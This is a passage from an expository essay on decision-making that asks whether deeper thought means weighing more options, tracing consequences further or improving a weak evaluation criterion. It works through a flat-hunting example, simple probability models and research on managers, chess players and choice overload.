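# Does deeper thought mean considering more options, and does more deliberation help when the evaluation criterion is weak?

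## What it means to think more before choosing

Deliberation is the thinking that a person or computer program does before choosing what to do. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study it, and most of their models include options, expectations about what each option would lead to, and a way of judging the results. A deliberator with more time can use it on any of these parts, but time used on one is not available for the others. People who tell a friend to "think harder" rarely specify which part they mean.

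A woman moving to a new city needs a flat. She could rent about 400 of the flats on the listing sites, and so far she has read eight of the listings. She compares flats with a rough score, giving one point each for rent under €1,200 a month, at least 50 square metres, a trip to her new job of less than half an hour, a balcony, and rooms that look bright in the photographs. She plans to take the flat with the most points. She wants to be glad a year from now that she lives there, but no item on her list measures that.

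Thinking more before choosing can mean considering more options, examining a few options more closely, or improving the criterion used to judge them. Suppose a woman is choosing among eight flats, which she scores on five points, and has a free evening before she must decide. She could read more listings. She could take two or three of the eight and work out what living in each would be like, considering the bar downstairs on a Friday night, the walk from the tram in January, and the rent increase after twelve months. Or she could improve the score, perhaps by asking friends what they came to regret about their own flats and noticing that none of her five points covers noise. A person can do a great deal of one kind of thinking and none of the others.

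### Options, consequences and the score

Much of the vocabulary for separating these activities goes back to 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, distinguished all the alternatives open to a chooser from the subset that the chooser "considers" or "perceives". That subset is the *option set*. The renter's option set is her eight flats; she can't pick any of the other 392 because she has never thought of them. *Breadth* is the number of different options a deliberator considers, so considering twenty more listings would raise her breadth from 8 to 28.

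Simon's model then maps each option to its possible outcomes and assigns a pay-off to each outcome. He allowed that a chooser might use a simplified pay-off function to approximate a richer one, and the two need separate names. The *evaluation criterion* is the score, rule or judgement the deliberator uses to compare options. *True value* is how good an option is by the standard the deliberator really cares about. The criterion estimates true value, whether accurately or not. For the renter, the criterion is the tally out of five and the true value is how glad she will be.

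True value here can mean any standard of "going well" other than the score itself, not only pleasure or contentment. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) lists several standards that theorists have used, including evolutionary fitness, objective goodness and success at whatever task an experimenter sets. The deliberator doesn't have to know her own standard in full. Simon remarked that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some, and a person who has only lived on quiet streets may not know how much tram noise would bother her.

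*Depth* is how far the deliberator follows an option's consequences before judging it. If the renter scores a listing as it stands, she follows none. If she pictures her first week in the flat and judges that, she has gone a step further, and the first winter and the renewal of the lease are further steps. Wherever she stops, she needs a criterion to judge the situation she has reached. Simon illustrated this with an imaginary chess game that pays the players every ten moves according to the pieces they have left. A player planning ahead has to include some estimate of how good the position is at the "planning horizon". Unless the deliberator can follow events all the way to the end, extra depth only changes where she applies her criterion.

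Considering more options (breadth) leaves less effort for following each one further ahead (depth). *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe, 2021) gives the example of someone planning a holiday, who must choose a country, then a city, then a restaurant. With ten choices at each stage, there are 10 countries, 100 cities and 1,000 restaurants. The planner can take only a fixed number of samples, each of which indicates how good one place is likely to be. Six samples could cover six countries but no cities or restaurants, or two countries, two cities and two restaurants.

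Other authors use "depth" and "breadth" differently. In *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021), depth is how much a decision maker samples each option, as when the renter visits the same flat three times. Repeat visits make her judgement of the flat steadier but don't trace consequences any further, so they belong with improvements to the criterion. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, define depth as the number of steps over which a reasoner traces consequences, which fits the usage above, but their breadth is the number of affected parties, and interactions among them, that a moral reasoner represents separately. A renter who starts to weigh her partner's commute and the sleep of the neighbour downstairs has gained breadth in their sense by changing her criterion, though she is still choosing among eight flats.

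### How a criterion can be weak

A criterion is weak when its scores correlate poorly with true value. Suppose the renter could learn how glad each of the 400 flats would make her, and plotted that against the flats' points. The plot would show a narrow rising band if her criterion were strong and something closer to a cloud if it were weak. Three faults can make a criterion weak.

One is random error. The renter looked up the trip to work on a day when it took 28 minutes, but on another day it would have taken 33. She judged one set of photographs in daylight and the next on her phone at midnight. If she scored the same flats again next week, some would gain a point and others would lose one, for reasons unrelated to the flats. The Jason Collins blog's *Noise* compares this to a bathroom scale that gives a different reading each time you step on it. You can't tell from a single reading that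 anything is wrong. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called noise a statistical phenomenon because it shows up only across many judgements of the same kind.

Systematic error skews judgments in one direction. Flats on the main road tend to be cheap, close to the tram and, with nothing tall opposite, bright. They score well for this, and they lose no points for traffic noise because the renter left noise out of her score. She could score them a hundred times and overrate them every time. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that bias, put simply, is the average error in judgments, so averaging more of the same judgments won't remove it.

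A systematic error can also be harmless. The bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy still ranks two people correctly by weight. If the renter overrated every flat by the same amount, she would still make the same choice, unless she were also comparing the flats with something outside the score, such as staying where she is. An error damages the choice when it favours some options over others, as hers favours flats on the main road.

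The remaining fault is coarseness, meaning that the criterion has too few grades to tell options apart. Even if the renter measures everything perfectly, a flat of 51 square metres and a flat of 90 get the same single point. Her score has six possible values, from 0 to 5, so if she scored all 400 flats, at least 67 would share the same value. She would be choosing more or less at random among the flats tied at the top.

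Simon's example of a coarse criterion was a man selling a house, who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. He would find $16,000 and $25,000 equally satisfactory. Simon knew the objection that a rational person would prefer the larger sum. He replied, among other things, that the offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never has both to choose between. The objection has more force for the renter, who can compare her flats side by side.

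These faults often occur together, and the renter's score has all of them. Each needs a different repair. Repeated measurement reduces random error, outside information such as her friends' regrets can help correct systematic error, and finer grades reduce coarseness. Someone who knows only that her score is poor doesn't yet know which repair to make.

### Why thinking is itself something to choose

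If thinking took no time or effort, she could score all 400 flats, imagine ten years in each and refine the score for as long as she liked. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives the ideal procedure in a few lines of pseudo-code: evaluate every option, keep the best so far, and return it at the end. This works when there are few options, but when there are many, a real agent can inspect only a negligible fraction of them. Looking ahead makes the problem worse because possible futures multiply at every step. Simon estimated that a chess middle game has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight by each player.

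*Bounded rationality* is rational choice under such limits, which Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, describes as limits "of both knowledge and computational capacity". The traditional standard ignores both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Delay can also make a decision less useful. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that it is not much use to take ten minutes working out what would have been best ten minutes ago, and the flat the renter settles on at midnight may have gone to someone else at nine. Thinking about one thing also leaves less time to think about another. In *How Much Thought*, the blogger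 jimrandomh (2009) describes a man who spends ten minutes deciding what to order in a restaurant while knowing that he would be happier talking to the people at his table. How much to think, and about what, is therefore also a decision with benefits and drawbacks.

Icard notes that researchers use the phrase in two ways. Some use it for the ways people fall short of an ideal that remains the proper standard. Others use it for a separate standard, by which a person chooses well if she does as well as anyone could with her time and her brain. Icard adopts the second meaning and writes the value of a way of deciding as V = U − C, where U is how well the agent does by following it and C is a penalty for the time and mental effort it takes. The renter who never saw the best flat has fallen short by the first standard, but by the second she may have done nothing wrong, and the interesting question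 is whether she used her evening for the right kind of thinking.

### Two questions

The first question is which of the three activities makes thought deeper. When people praise deep thought, they mean thought that gets closer to the right choice, so the dispute is over which activity does that. In the technical sense of "depth", only following consequences adds depth, but that doesn't show that a renter who has compared 28 flats has thought less deeply than one who has imagined what winter would be like in two. The second question is whether more thinking still improves the choice when the criterion is weak.

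A little arithmetic helps to keep the two apart. Suppose the best of the 400 flats has a true value of 90 on a scale of 100, the best of the renter's eight has 80, and the one with the most points has 65. She ends up 25 short of the best flat in the city. Of that shortfall, 10 comes from her option set, which never included the best flat, and 15 from her criterion, which put the wrong one of the eight on top. In general,

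total shortfall = (best of all − best in the option set) + (best in the option set − the one chosen).

Adding flats shrinks the first bracket or leaves it unchanged, and its effect on the second depends on how well the score ranks the new flats. Imagining life in the eight flats, or improving the score, affects only the second bracket. We can then treat the question of what makes thought deeper as a question about which of these efforts is the best use of the renter's evening. To find out whether more thinking helps under a weak criterion, we hold the quality of the score fixed and check whether the sum of the brackets keeps falling as the effort grows.

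The two questions are independent. Someone who believes that deep thought consists in following consequences can either accept or deny that it backfires when the judgement at the end is poor, and so can someone who believes it consists in considering more options. Improving the criterion is a special case because it removes the weakness assumed in the second question, so that question is mostly about adding options and looking further ahead.

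Advocates of breadth hold that the renter's worst mistake is to overlook the best flat, so deeper thought means considering more flats. Advocates of depth would have her drop most of the flats early and think through how the remaining few would turn out over the winter and when the lease is renewed. Others would have her re-examine the score first, because every later comparison relies on it. Theorists who work with the *value of computation*, the expected improvement in the choice from one more piece of thinking minus the value of the time and effort it takes, favour none of the three in advance. They would have her do whichever has the highest value at each point and stop when none has a positive value. The most sceptical position is that with a weak score she should stop adding flats early, because the highest-scoring flat out of many tends to be worth less than its score, an effect called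 the *optimizer's curse*.

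## The case for considering more options

Ten points of the renter's 25-point shortfall came from a flat she never read about, and she could have recovered them only by reading more listings. People who favour breadth can add that this kind of loss is hard to notice. A year after moving in, the renter will know about the tram noise and may decide to score noise next time, but she will probably never learn that a better flat was on the market in the same week. She will therefore have reason to fix her criterion but little reason to read more listings, so if she has been reading too few, she may continue to do so.

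### Thinking as a search

The psychologist Jonathan Baron, in *Thinking and Deciding*, describes all thinking as a mixture of search and inference. People search for possibilities, goals and evidence. In flat-hunting, one of his examples, the possibilities are the flats, the goals are criteria such as rent, safety and distance from work, and the evidence is anything that bears on how well a flat meets a goal, including an imagined scenario. Inference means using the evidence to raise or lower one's opinion of each possibility.

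Baron's framework allows for all three uses of the renter's evening and doesn't rank them. It supports the case for breadth because one kind of search often leads to another. He describes a student with room for one elective course, who asks a friend for ideas. The friend recommends a course on the Soviet Union and mentions that it involves a lot of reading and a twenty-page paper. Only then does the student realise that he was hoping for something easier. His only goal had been to find a course, which gave him no basis for choosing between them. Considering an actual option gave him a better criterion. In the same way, the renter's ninth listing might mention triple glazing and remind her that she forgot to score noise.

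Baron also points out that one possibility can be evidence against another. A flat at €1,190 without a balcony looks reasonable until the renter sees one with a balcony on the same street for €1,100. He also suggests that the student framed his problem too narrowly. If the student asked what to do with the opportunity, instead of which course to take, he might think of an independent project with a professor. Similarly, the renter might think of subletting for six months while she gets to know the city.

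Baron (1993), in *Why teach thinking?*, argues that the most pervasive fault in thinking is a bias towards possibilities that seem strong at the start. He cites work by David Perkins, who asked people to list arguments about a policy question, such as whether their state should require the return of glass bottles. They listed far more arguments for their own side. When Perkins's team pushed them for extra arguments, they came up with far more for the other side, so they had known these arguments but hadn't looked for them. The experiment concerned arguments rather than options, so it supports considering more options only by analogy. But the same bias may well affect choices between options, as when a renter who falls for the third flat she sees reads the next five listings for their faults.

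Baron's proposed remedy is "actively open-minded thinking", which Penn Almanac's *Talk About Teaching* sums up as thorough and fair search, fair inference and appropriate confidence. Baron argues that even a thorough search should stop once the expected drawbacks of searching further exceed the expected benefits, because continuing would leave the thinker worse off.

Standard decision theory is a method for choosing among options, but it doesn't specify which options to include. Under the theory, the renter multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. She would follow it perfectly even if she read only two listings, both for damp basements, and took the less damp one.

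The philosopher Igor Douven objected to this in *Decision Theory and the Rationality of Further Deliberation* (2002). He argued that Bayesian decision theory relies on the fiction that agents are simply given their options, and so ignores facts that matter a great deal when we judge a decision. He extended the Bayesian framework to cover those facts.

On an account of this kind, looking for more options is itself an act with an expected value. The renter can't calculate the value of a flat she has never heard of, but she can estimate what she would usually find in half an hour on the listing sites. She should look if the likely improvement is worth more to her than the half-hour. This works well for flats, because she has already read some listings. It works less well for someone facing an unfamiliar kind of problem, who has no past searches to go by and may not suspect that other options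 exist.

### What one more option is worth

Suppose the renter's criterion is perfect, so she always recognises the best flat she has read about. Suppose also that the true values of the city's flats follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them lie between 50 and 70. A later section covers how errors in the score change the results.

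If she reads about one flat at random, she can expect a score of 60. If she reads about two and takes the better one, she can expect about 65.6, which is 0.56 standard deviations above the average flat. This is because the higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The expected average is still 60, and the gap between two random flats averages 11.3 points.

For any number of options n, the expected best, in standard deviations above the average, is

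E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a random option falls below x. The formula says that one of the n options lands at x and the other n − 1 fall below it.

| Flats considered | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected true value | Points added by the last flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | – |
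| 2 | 0.56 | 65.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 68.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.1 | 0.04 |

If the chooser has a perfect criterion, considering more options never lowers the expected value of the best one, because she can ignore any that don't help. But the gains shrink quickly. Going from one flat to two adds more than half as much as going from ten to a hundred. The renter can expect to gain about six points by going from eight listings to 28, and about two more from another twenty. So the case for considering more options is strongest when someone is about to act on the only one she has thought of.

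The gains shrink this fast partly because extreme values are so rare in a bell curve. In fields where a few options are worth many times the typical one, as may be true of research ideas or start-up companies, adding options keeps helping for longer. The Pareto distribution is a common model for such quantities, and with an exponent of 2, the expected value of the best option roughly triples as the number of options grows from ten to a hundred.

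The options also have to differ from one another. The table assumes that the flats' values are unrelated. If every pair of flats has a correlation of 0.75, the gains are half as large, and the best of a hundred is expected to be 1.25 standard deviations above average, slightly below the 1.27 expected for the best of six unrelated flats. A renter who reads a hundred listings in the same new development may therefore learn less about what she could have than one who reads six from different parts of the city.

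Suppose the effort of reading a listing and checking its details offsets one point of true value for the renter. If she has to fix the number of listings in advance, she should read six, because the sixth raises the expected best by 1.04 points and the seventh by only 0.85. After subtracting six points for the effort, she can expect 66.7.

She can do better by deciding after each listing whether to read another. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best rule for a chooser who knows how the options' values are distributed, when those values are independent. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) restates it. Each unexamined option has a *reservation value*, the amount her best find so far would have to be worth for her to be indifferent between examining that option and stopping. She examines options in descending order of reservation value and stops once her best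 find is worth more than the reservation value of every remaining option.

For the renter, every unread listing has a reservation value of 69, so she should take the first flat worth at least that much. About 18 per cent of flats qualify. On average she reads five or six listings and finds a flat worth about 74.5, which leaves her with 69 after the deduction for each listing she reads. If that deduction fell to a tenth of a point, perhaps because a website showed all the details on one page, she should hold out for a flat worth at least 79 and expect to read about 38 listings.

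### What happens in organizations

Managers often consider only one option. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) covers 356 decisions by senior managers in companies, public agencies and non-profit organizations in the United States and Canada, on matters such as new products, equipment, staffing and mergers. Nutt interviewed the person responsible for each decision and at least one other participant, reconstructed the steps they had taken, and followed the decision for two years. Managers developed several options in fewer than 20 per cent of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the rest.

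One of Nutt's cases shows how a firm can fixate on a single option. During an energy crisis, an outside company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump if the manufacturer would develop a key part, the heat wheel. The chief executive agreed, and the firm spent eight years looking for a suitable material for the wheel without finding one. The project ended only when energy became cheaper. The chief executive didn't try to redesign the pump without the wheel or look for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and Nutt adds that nobody asked how else the firm might increase its sales.

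Nutt also sorted the decisions by how managers found their solutions.

| Where the solution came from | Decisions | Sustained for two years |
|---|---|---|
| A ready-made idea | 223 | 55% |
| The practices of one other organization | 25 | 59% |
| The best practices of several organizations | 21 | 71% |
| One round of search among vendors or consultants | 34 | 63% |
| Repeated rounds of search | 9 | 100% |
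| A custom design | 44 | 63% |

In both direct comparisons, looking at more sources was associated with better results, although the perfect record of repeated search comes from only nine decisions. If managers developed several options in about 70 of the 356 decisions, the observed gap in the main comparison is 14 points, but sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 26 points. Nutt's earlier study, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993), also supports considering more options. Across 168 decisions, managers who imposed a fully developed idea seldom succeeded, and those who designed something new did better when they sought several alternatives.

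Nutt's definition of success matters more than the size of his sample. He counted a decision as successful if the organization put it to use and kept using it. A completed merger was therefore a success regardless of how it affected the two companies. Biney, DesArmier and colleagues write that companies with a single alternative in this research made the "correct decision" about half the time, but Nutt's main measure was adoption, not correctness. He does report that adoption tended to rise with other indicators of a decision's value, so it is some evidence of true value. But he also recommends developing several options because a manager can use the rejected ones to show colleagues the merits of the one she prefers. An option she never seriously considered could raise the success rate in that way without improving the choice.

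Nutt also didn't assign managers to consider one option or several, so those who developed several may have had more time, better staff or fewer opponents, or may simply have been better managers. His own figures show how much other habits matter. When managers first showed people why a change was necessary and how it would improve performance, 96 per cent of decisions lasted two years, against 53 per cent when they issued an order. That gap is three times the one between considering several options and considering one. The sample wasn't random either, since in most cases an executive offered Nutt one of their own decisions to study.

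Gemunden and Hauschildt (1985) studied the same question in *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions*, which is probably the source of a figure that now circulates without their names. According to the blog post *How to make better decisions*, leaders at a medium-sized technology firm looked back on decisions from ten years before, and the share that had turned out really well was six times higher when they had considered two alternatives instead of one. This figure deserves little weight, for three reasons. The post doesn't give the shares themselves, and a rise from 1 per cent to 6 would mean something very different from a rise from 10 to 60. The leaders were also grading their own decisions, and people may remember having been thorough when things went well. Finally, the post attributes to Nutt the finding that leadership teams consider exactly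 one alternative in 70 per cent of important decisions, whereas his 1999 article implies more than 80.

Considering more options may not slow a decision down. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied executive teams at eight microcomputer firms and found that the fast teams developed more alternatives than the slow ones and used more information. They compared the alternatives side by side and fairly shallowly, instead of analysing one in depth before turning to the next. Comparison can save time because a plan's weakness may be obvious next to a rival but take weeks to find in isolation. Fast decisions of this kind also went with better company performance. But eight firms from one industry can only suggest such a pattern, and Eisenhardt presented her conclusions as propositions. Performance may also have influenced the number of alternatives,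 since a firm that was already doing well could probably afford more people to come up with them.

None of these studies randomly assigned similar teams to develop one option or several and then had outsiders judge how the decisions turned out, so they can't separate the effect of the options from the effect of the managers. The arithmetic is still the best reason to expect a second or third option to help. The organizational studies mainly show how often managers consider only one.

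### The jam objection

The usual evidence for the popular idea that too much choice is bad for us is a jam-tasting study that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped there bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. Auster and Che mention a similar result for retirement plans, which employees are less likely to join when the plans offer more funds. Psychologists call this effect *choice overload*.

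Choice overload does happen, but it isn't a general consequence of having many options. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero, though the results varied widely between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues looked for the source of that variation and found that a large assortment is more likely to cause overload when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they want to decide with little effort.

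The jam study is also weaker evidence against considering more options than it looks. Iyengar and Lepper measured how many shoppers bought a jar, not whether the buyers got a better jam. A shopper who tastes two of the 24 jams and walks away has considered only two options. Jams also differ little in value for most people. By the arithmetic above, a perfect judge could expect to gain only 0.68 standard deviations by tasting all 24 jams instead of six. If a standard deviation is worth 50 cents to her, the eighteen extra tastings would gain her 34 cents, and she could sensibly skip them.

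That explains why someone might ignore most of a large display, but not why they would buy nothing. In Weitzman's model an extra option can't put anyone off, because the chooser is free to leave it unopened. Auster and Che offer an explanation based on regret. Their chooser faces a row of closed boxes, each containing either a prize or nothing, and must pay for each one she opens. She has no idea how likely the prizes are, so she picks the strategy that minimizes her greatest possible regret. She has to guard against the case in which only one box holds a prize and she opens the wrong ones. Each new box is another place the prize might be, so adding boxes makes her less willing to start at all if they are no cheaper to open than her cheapest existing one.

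Auster and Che show that the problem gets worse when the boxes cost about the same to open, because the chooser then has no basis for deciding where to begin. They suggest that recommendations, or differences in the cost of opening boxes, would help by giving her a sequence to follow. A renter who opens a site with 400 unsorted listings may well close it. If the site lists the most promising flats first, she can start at the top and stop at the first one worth 69.

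## The case for following a few options further

In practice, the renter doesn't know what a flat is worth just from reading about it, although the arithmetic in favour of reading more listings assumed she did. Most of her shortfall came from choosing the wrong one of her eight flats, so she could have recovered that part without opening another listing. Advocates of depth think her case is typical, because much of what makes a flat, a chess move or a merger good or bad happens after the choice, and someone who only glances at each option is unlikely to foresee it.

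On this view, a person can think more deeply while considering fewer options. Suppose the renter keeps only two of her eight flats, one on the main road with five points and one in a side street with four. She imagines a January morning in each, and the main-road flat still looks better because it is brighter and closer to the tram. Then she imagines trying to sleep in July with the windows open and realizes that noise, which she had left out of her score, matters to her. She now prefers the side-street flat.

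### What strong chess players do

In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the classic study of how chess players think. He asked some of the world's best grandmasters and some weaker but still strong players to think aloud while they chose a move, then counted the moves they mentioned and measured how far ahead they followed each one. The grandmasters chose better moves, but they didn't consider many more moves or look much further ahead. Players in both groups discussed only a few of the thirty or so moves a typical position allows. They also kept returning to the same move and following it further, which de Groot called progressive deepening.

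These results only partly support the case for depth, because the grandmasters' strength didn't come from considering more moves, but it didn't seem to come from looking further ahead either. The usual explanation was that they recognised familiar patterns and so thought of good moves straight away. But people leave things out when they think aloud, and de Groot's weaker players were good enough that a difference in depth may have been hard to detect. In 2004 Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet reported that skilled players search deeper and also consider more moves, which suggests that breadth contributes to their skill too.

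Chess is so complex that researchers struggle to estimate how far ahead a player thinks from the moves alone. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row, and then searches ahead along the most promising sequences of moves.

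The fitted model gave three measurements of each player. The first, planning depth, was the length of the line of play that was best for both sides according to the model. The second was how often the player overlooked a feature. The third, the strength of the player's evaluation criterion, was the correlation between the player's scores for positions and their true values.

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. They improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, enough to score roughly 63 per cent against their earlier selves. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' scoring rules got slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games.

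This is good evidence that people improve partly by looking further ahead, but greater depth accounted for less than half of the improvement. The larger gain came from overlooking fewer features, which reduced random error in how players judged positions. The laboratory players had little room to improve their scoring rules because they began with fairly good ones. The app users began with worse rules, which improved as they looked further ahead. The researchers suspect that experts at chess or Go, where many important features aren't obvious, also know better what to look for.

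Extra depth didn't always help, either. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave another thirty people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further ahead but played no better. Judging by the model, they overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit. All of these depths are inferences from the model, which correctly predicted about 41 per cent of moves in a separate experiment. Its estimates of four to six moves are also higher than players' own reports.

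Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate the study to the old dispute over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be hard to separate. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the important features of a position from memory. They suggest that a player who recognises those features quickly can judge more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

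### When the first idea is usually the best

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders said they rarely compared options. A commander would recognise the kind of fire he was facing, think of one thing to do, and imagine doing it. If he foresaw a problem, he would change the plan or think of another. He followed the consequences of one option before considering a second, which he often didn't need.

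Klein relied on people's memories of past fires. A commander may have forgotten an option he rejected in a second, and nobody could check whether a plan he never thought of would have worked better.

Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab studied the same idea under more controlled conditions in *Take The First* (2003). They showed handball players videos of attacks, froze the picture, and asked them for the first action that came to mind, then any others, and finally the best one. Later options tended to be worse than earlier ones, so a player who kept thinking of alternatives had more chances to abandon a good idea for a worse one. Johnson and Raab proposed that people experienced at a task often do well to choose one of the first options they think of.

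Whether this advice works depends on the order in which options come to mind. Suppose a player thinks of three passes worth 80, 74 and 68, in that order. If he judges them perfectly, he picks the first, so considering the other two makes no difference. If his estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, he will rate the second pass above the first about 24 per cent of the time, so considering it lowers the expected value of his choice from 80 to 78.6.

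If the same three passes come to mind in random order, the first is worth 74 on average. Considering a second pass then raises the expected value to 76.7, even though the player's judgement is no better. An expert can therefore lose by considering a second option where a beginner would gain.

People may choose their first idea simply because they are attached to it, so choosing it often doesn't show that it's a good one. In *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, 97 children aged 6 to 13 watched football scenes, thought of 2.21 options on average, and chose the first in 74 per cent of cases. When they had less time, they thought of fewer but better options, which fits the advice to take the first. But older children thought of more options than younger ones and made better final decisions, so having fewer ideas isn't by itself a sign of skill.

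Chess allows a better test, because grandmasters and computers can rate every move a player suggests. Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues (2022) showed positions to 34 players and asked them to give a quick intuitive move, then suggest other good moves, then choose the best. The players suggested about three moves per position, and quality fell from the first move to the second and again to the third.

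Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them weaker than Medvegy's best. The lower-rated players' first moves were not clearly better than their later ones. This is what we would expect if players learn to think of good moves first as they gain expertise, but the experiment used only four positions, and one of them had six good moves. The players' intuitive choices were no worse than their choices after more thought, so considering the extra moves didn't help them much.

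### How many options deserve a closer look

A chooser without an expert's intuition may still do best to examine only a few options. In *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020) worked out how many. Their chooser faces many options, each with an unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. She has a fixed number of samples, and each sample is a single trial of one option that ends in success or failure. She must allocate all her samples before seeing any results, much as a student enrols in courses before term starts. She then picks the option with the highest estimated chance of success.

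If an option succeeds s times in L trials, her best estimate of its chance of success is (s + 1)/(L + 2). An option that succeeded in its only trial gets an estimate of 67 per cent, and one that succeeded nine times in ten gets 83 per cent. If she gives L trials to each of M options, the expected chance of success of the one she picks is

U = 1 − Σ (s + 1)ᴹ / [(L + 1)ᴹ (L + 2)], summed over s from 0 to L.

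The ratio (s + 1)/(L + 1) is the chance that one option succeeds at most s times, so raising it to the power M gives the chance that none of the M options does better than that. The formula gives these results for three budgets:

| Samples available | One sample per option | Half the samples on each of two options | Best even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.6% | 61.1% | 64.6% (4 options, 1 sample each) |
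| 10 | 66.6% | 63.9% | 71.6% (5 options, 2 samples each) |
| 100 | 66.7% | 66.3% | 86.9% (10 options, 10 samples each) |

With four samples, she should try as many options as she can, but with a hundred, she should use them on only ten of the hundred options she could have tried. Trying more options once each eventually stops helping because a single trial shows only whether an option succeeded or failed. If she tried all hundred once, about fifty would succeed, and she would have no basis for choosing among them. Adding more options wouldn't help her tell them apart, because her criterion would still be too coarse.

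For larger budgets, the best number of options grows roughly with the square root of the budget, so a chooser with a hundred times as many samples should examine about ten times as many options. The switch away from pure breadth comes at about five samples in the simplest version, about three when most options are good, and about ten when most are bad, because the chooser then has to look more widely to find a good one. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* describes a related model in which the chooser divides up a fixed amount of sampling time and should examine exactly five options when that time is short.

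The result favours narrow search less if the chooser can see some outcomes before using her whole budget. She should begin with many options and use her remaining samples on those that have done best. Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that a chooser examines more options this way than under a fixed plan. The renter is usually in this position, since she can read a dozen listings quickly before deciding which flats to visit.

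People come fairly close to the best balance between trying many options and sampling a few more thoroughly, even without being told the theory. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022) gave people between 2 and 32 coins to buy sample apricots from up to 32 suppliers before ordering 100 apricots from one of them. With two or three coins, people tried almost as many suppliers as they had coins. With the largest budgets, they tried about four suppliers for every ten coins. They tried too few suppliers when most were bad and too many when most were good, but these errors only slightly worsened their results.

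In these experiments and models, "depth" means sampling the same option repeatedly rather than looking ahead. The closest equivalent to looking ahead is the holiday problem, which involves choosing a country, a city and a restaurant. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe found that in large problems of this kind, the best policy is generally to take few samples at each stage to leave some for later stages.

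A simplified version, in which the three stages matter equally and the planner can judge each place perfectly, shows why. If she uses all six samples on countries and leaves the city and restaurant to chance, she can expect to gain 1.27 standard deviations over a random holiday. If she compares two countries, then two cities in the better country, then two restaurants in the better city, she can expect to gain 0.56 at each stage, or about 1.69 in total. The second option at any stage adds much more than the sixth, so the diminishing returns that limit the case for breadth also support looking ahead.

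### Choosing what to think about

Before the renter can examine two flats closely, she has to decide which two. Earlier research found that people tend to think first about the kinds of option that have usually worked well for them. *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve* (Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger, 2024) tested whether people do something similar when they have no experience to go by. Participants saw an unfinished block puzzle and six loose pieces. Larger pieces were worth more points, but only if they fitted, and participants had to rotate a piece in their minds to find out whether it did. After some time to think, participants had to choose between two of the pieces.

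People concentrated on the large pieces. The researchers asked them which pieces they had thought about and measured how fast they chose, since a slow choice suggests that someone is rotating a piece for the first time. In other versions of the task, such as when one piece was much worse than the rest, identifying the bad pieces was more useful, and people switched to thinking about those. A renter might sensibly do the same and spend her time checking for the one flat with a ruinous lease.

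People also adjust how far they look ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) compares people's initial plans with those of computer planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead. In each group of problems, people's plans best matched those of the planner that looked only as far ahead as the problem required.

This makes it easier to defend considering only a few options, but it also exposes a weakness in the case for depth. The first impression people use to narrow their options is an evaluation criterion too, and usually a cruder one than the judgement that follows. If the renter picks her two finalists by their points, she may drop the quietest flat before she imagines sleeping in it, and thinking carefully about the other two won't put it back on her list.

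### Combining more facts

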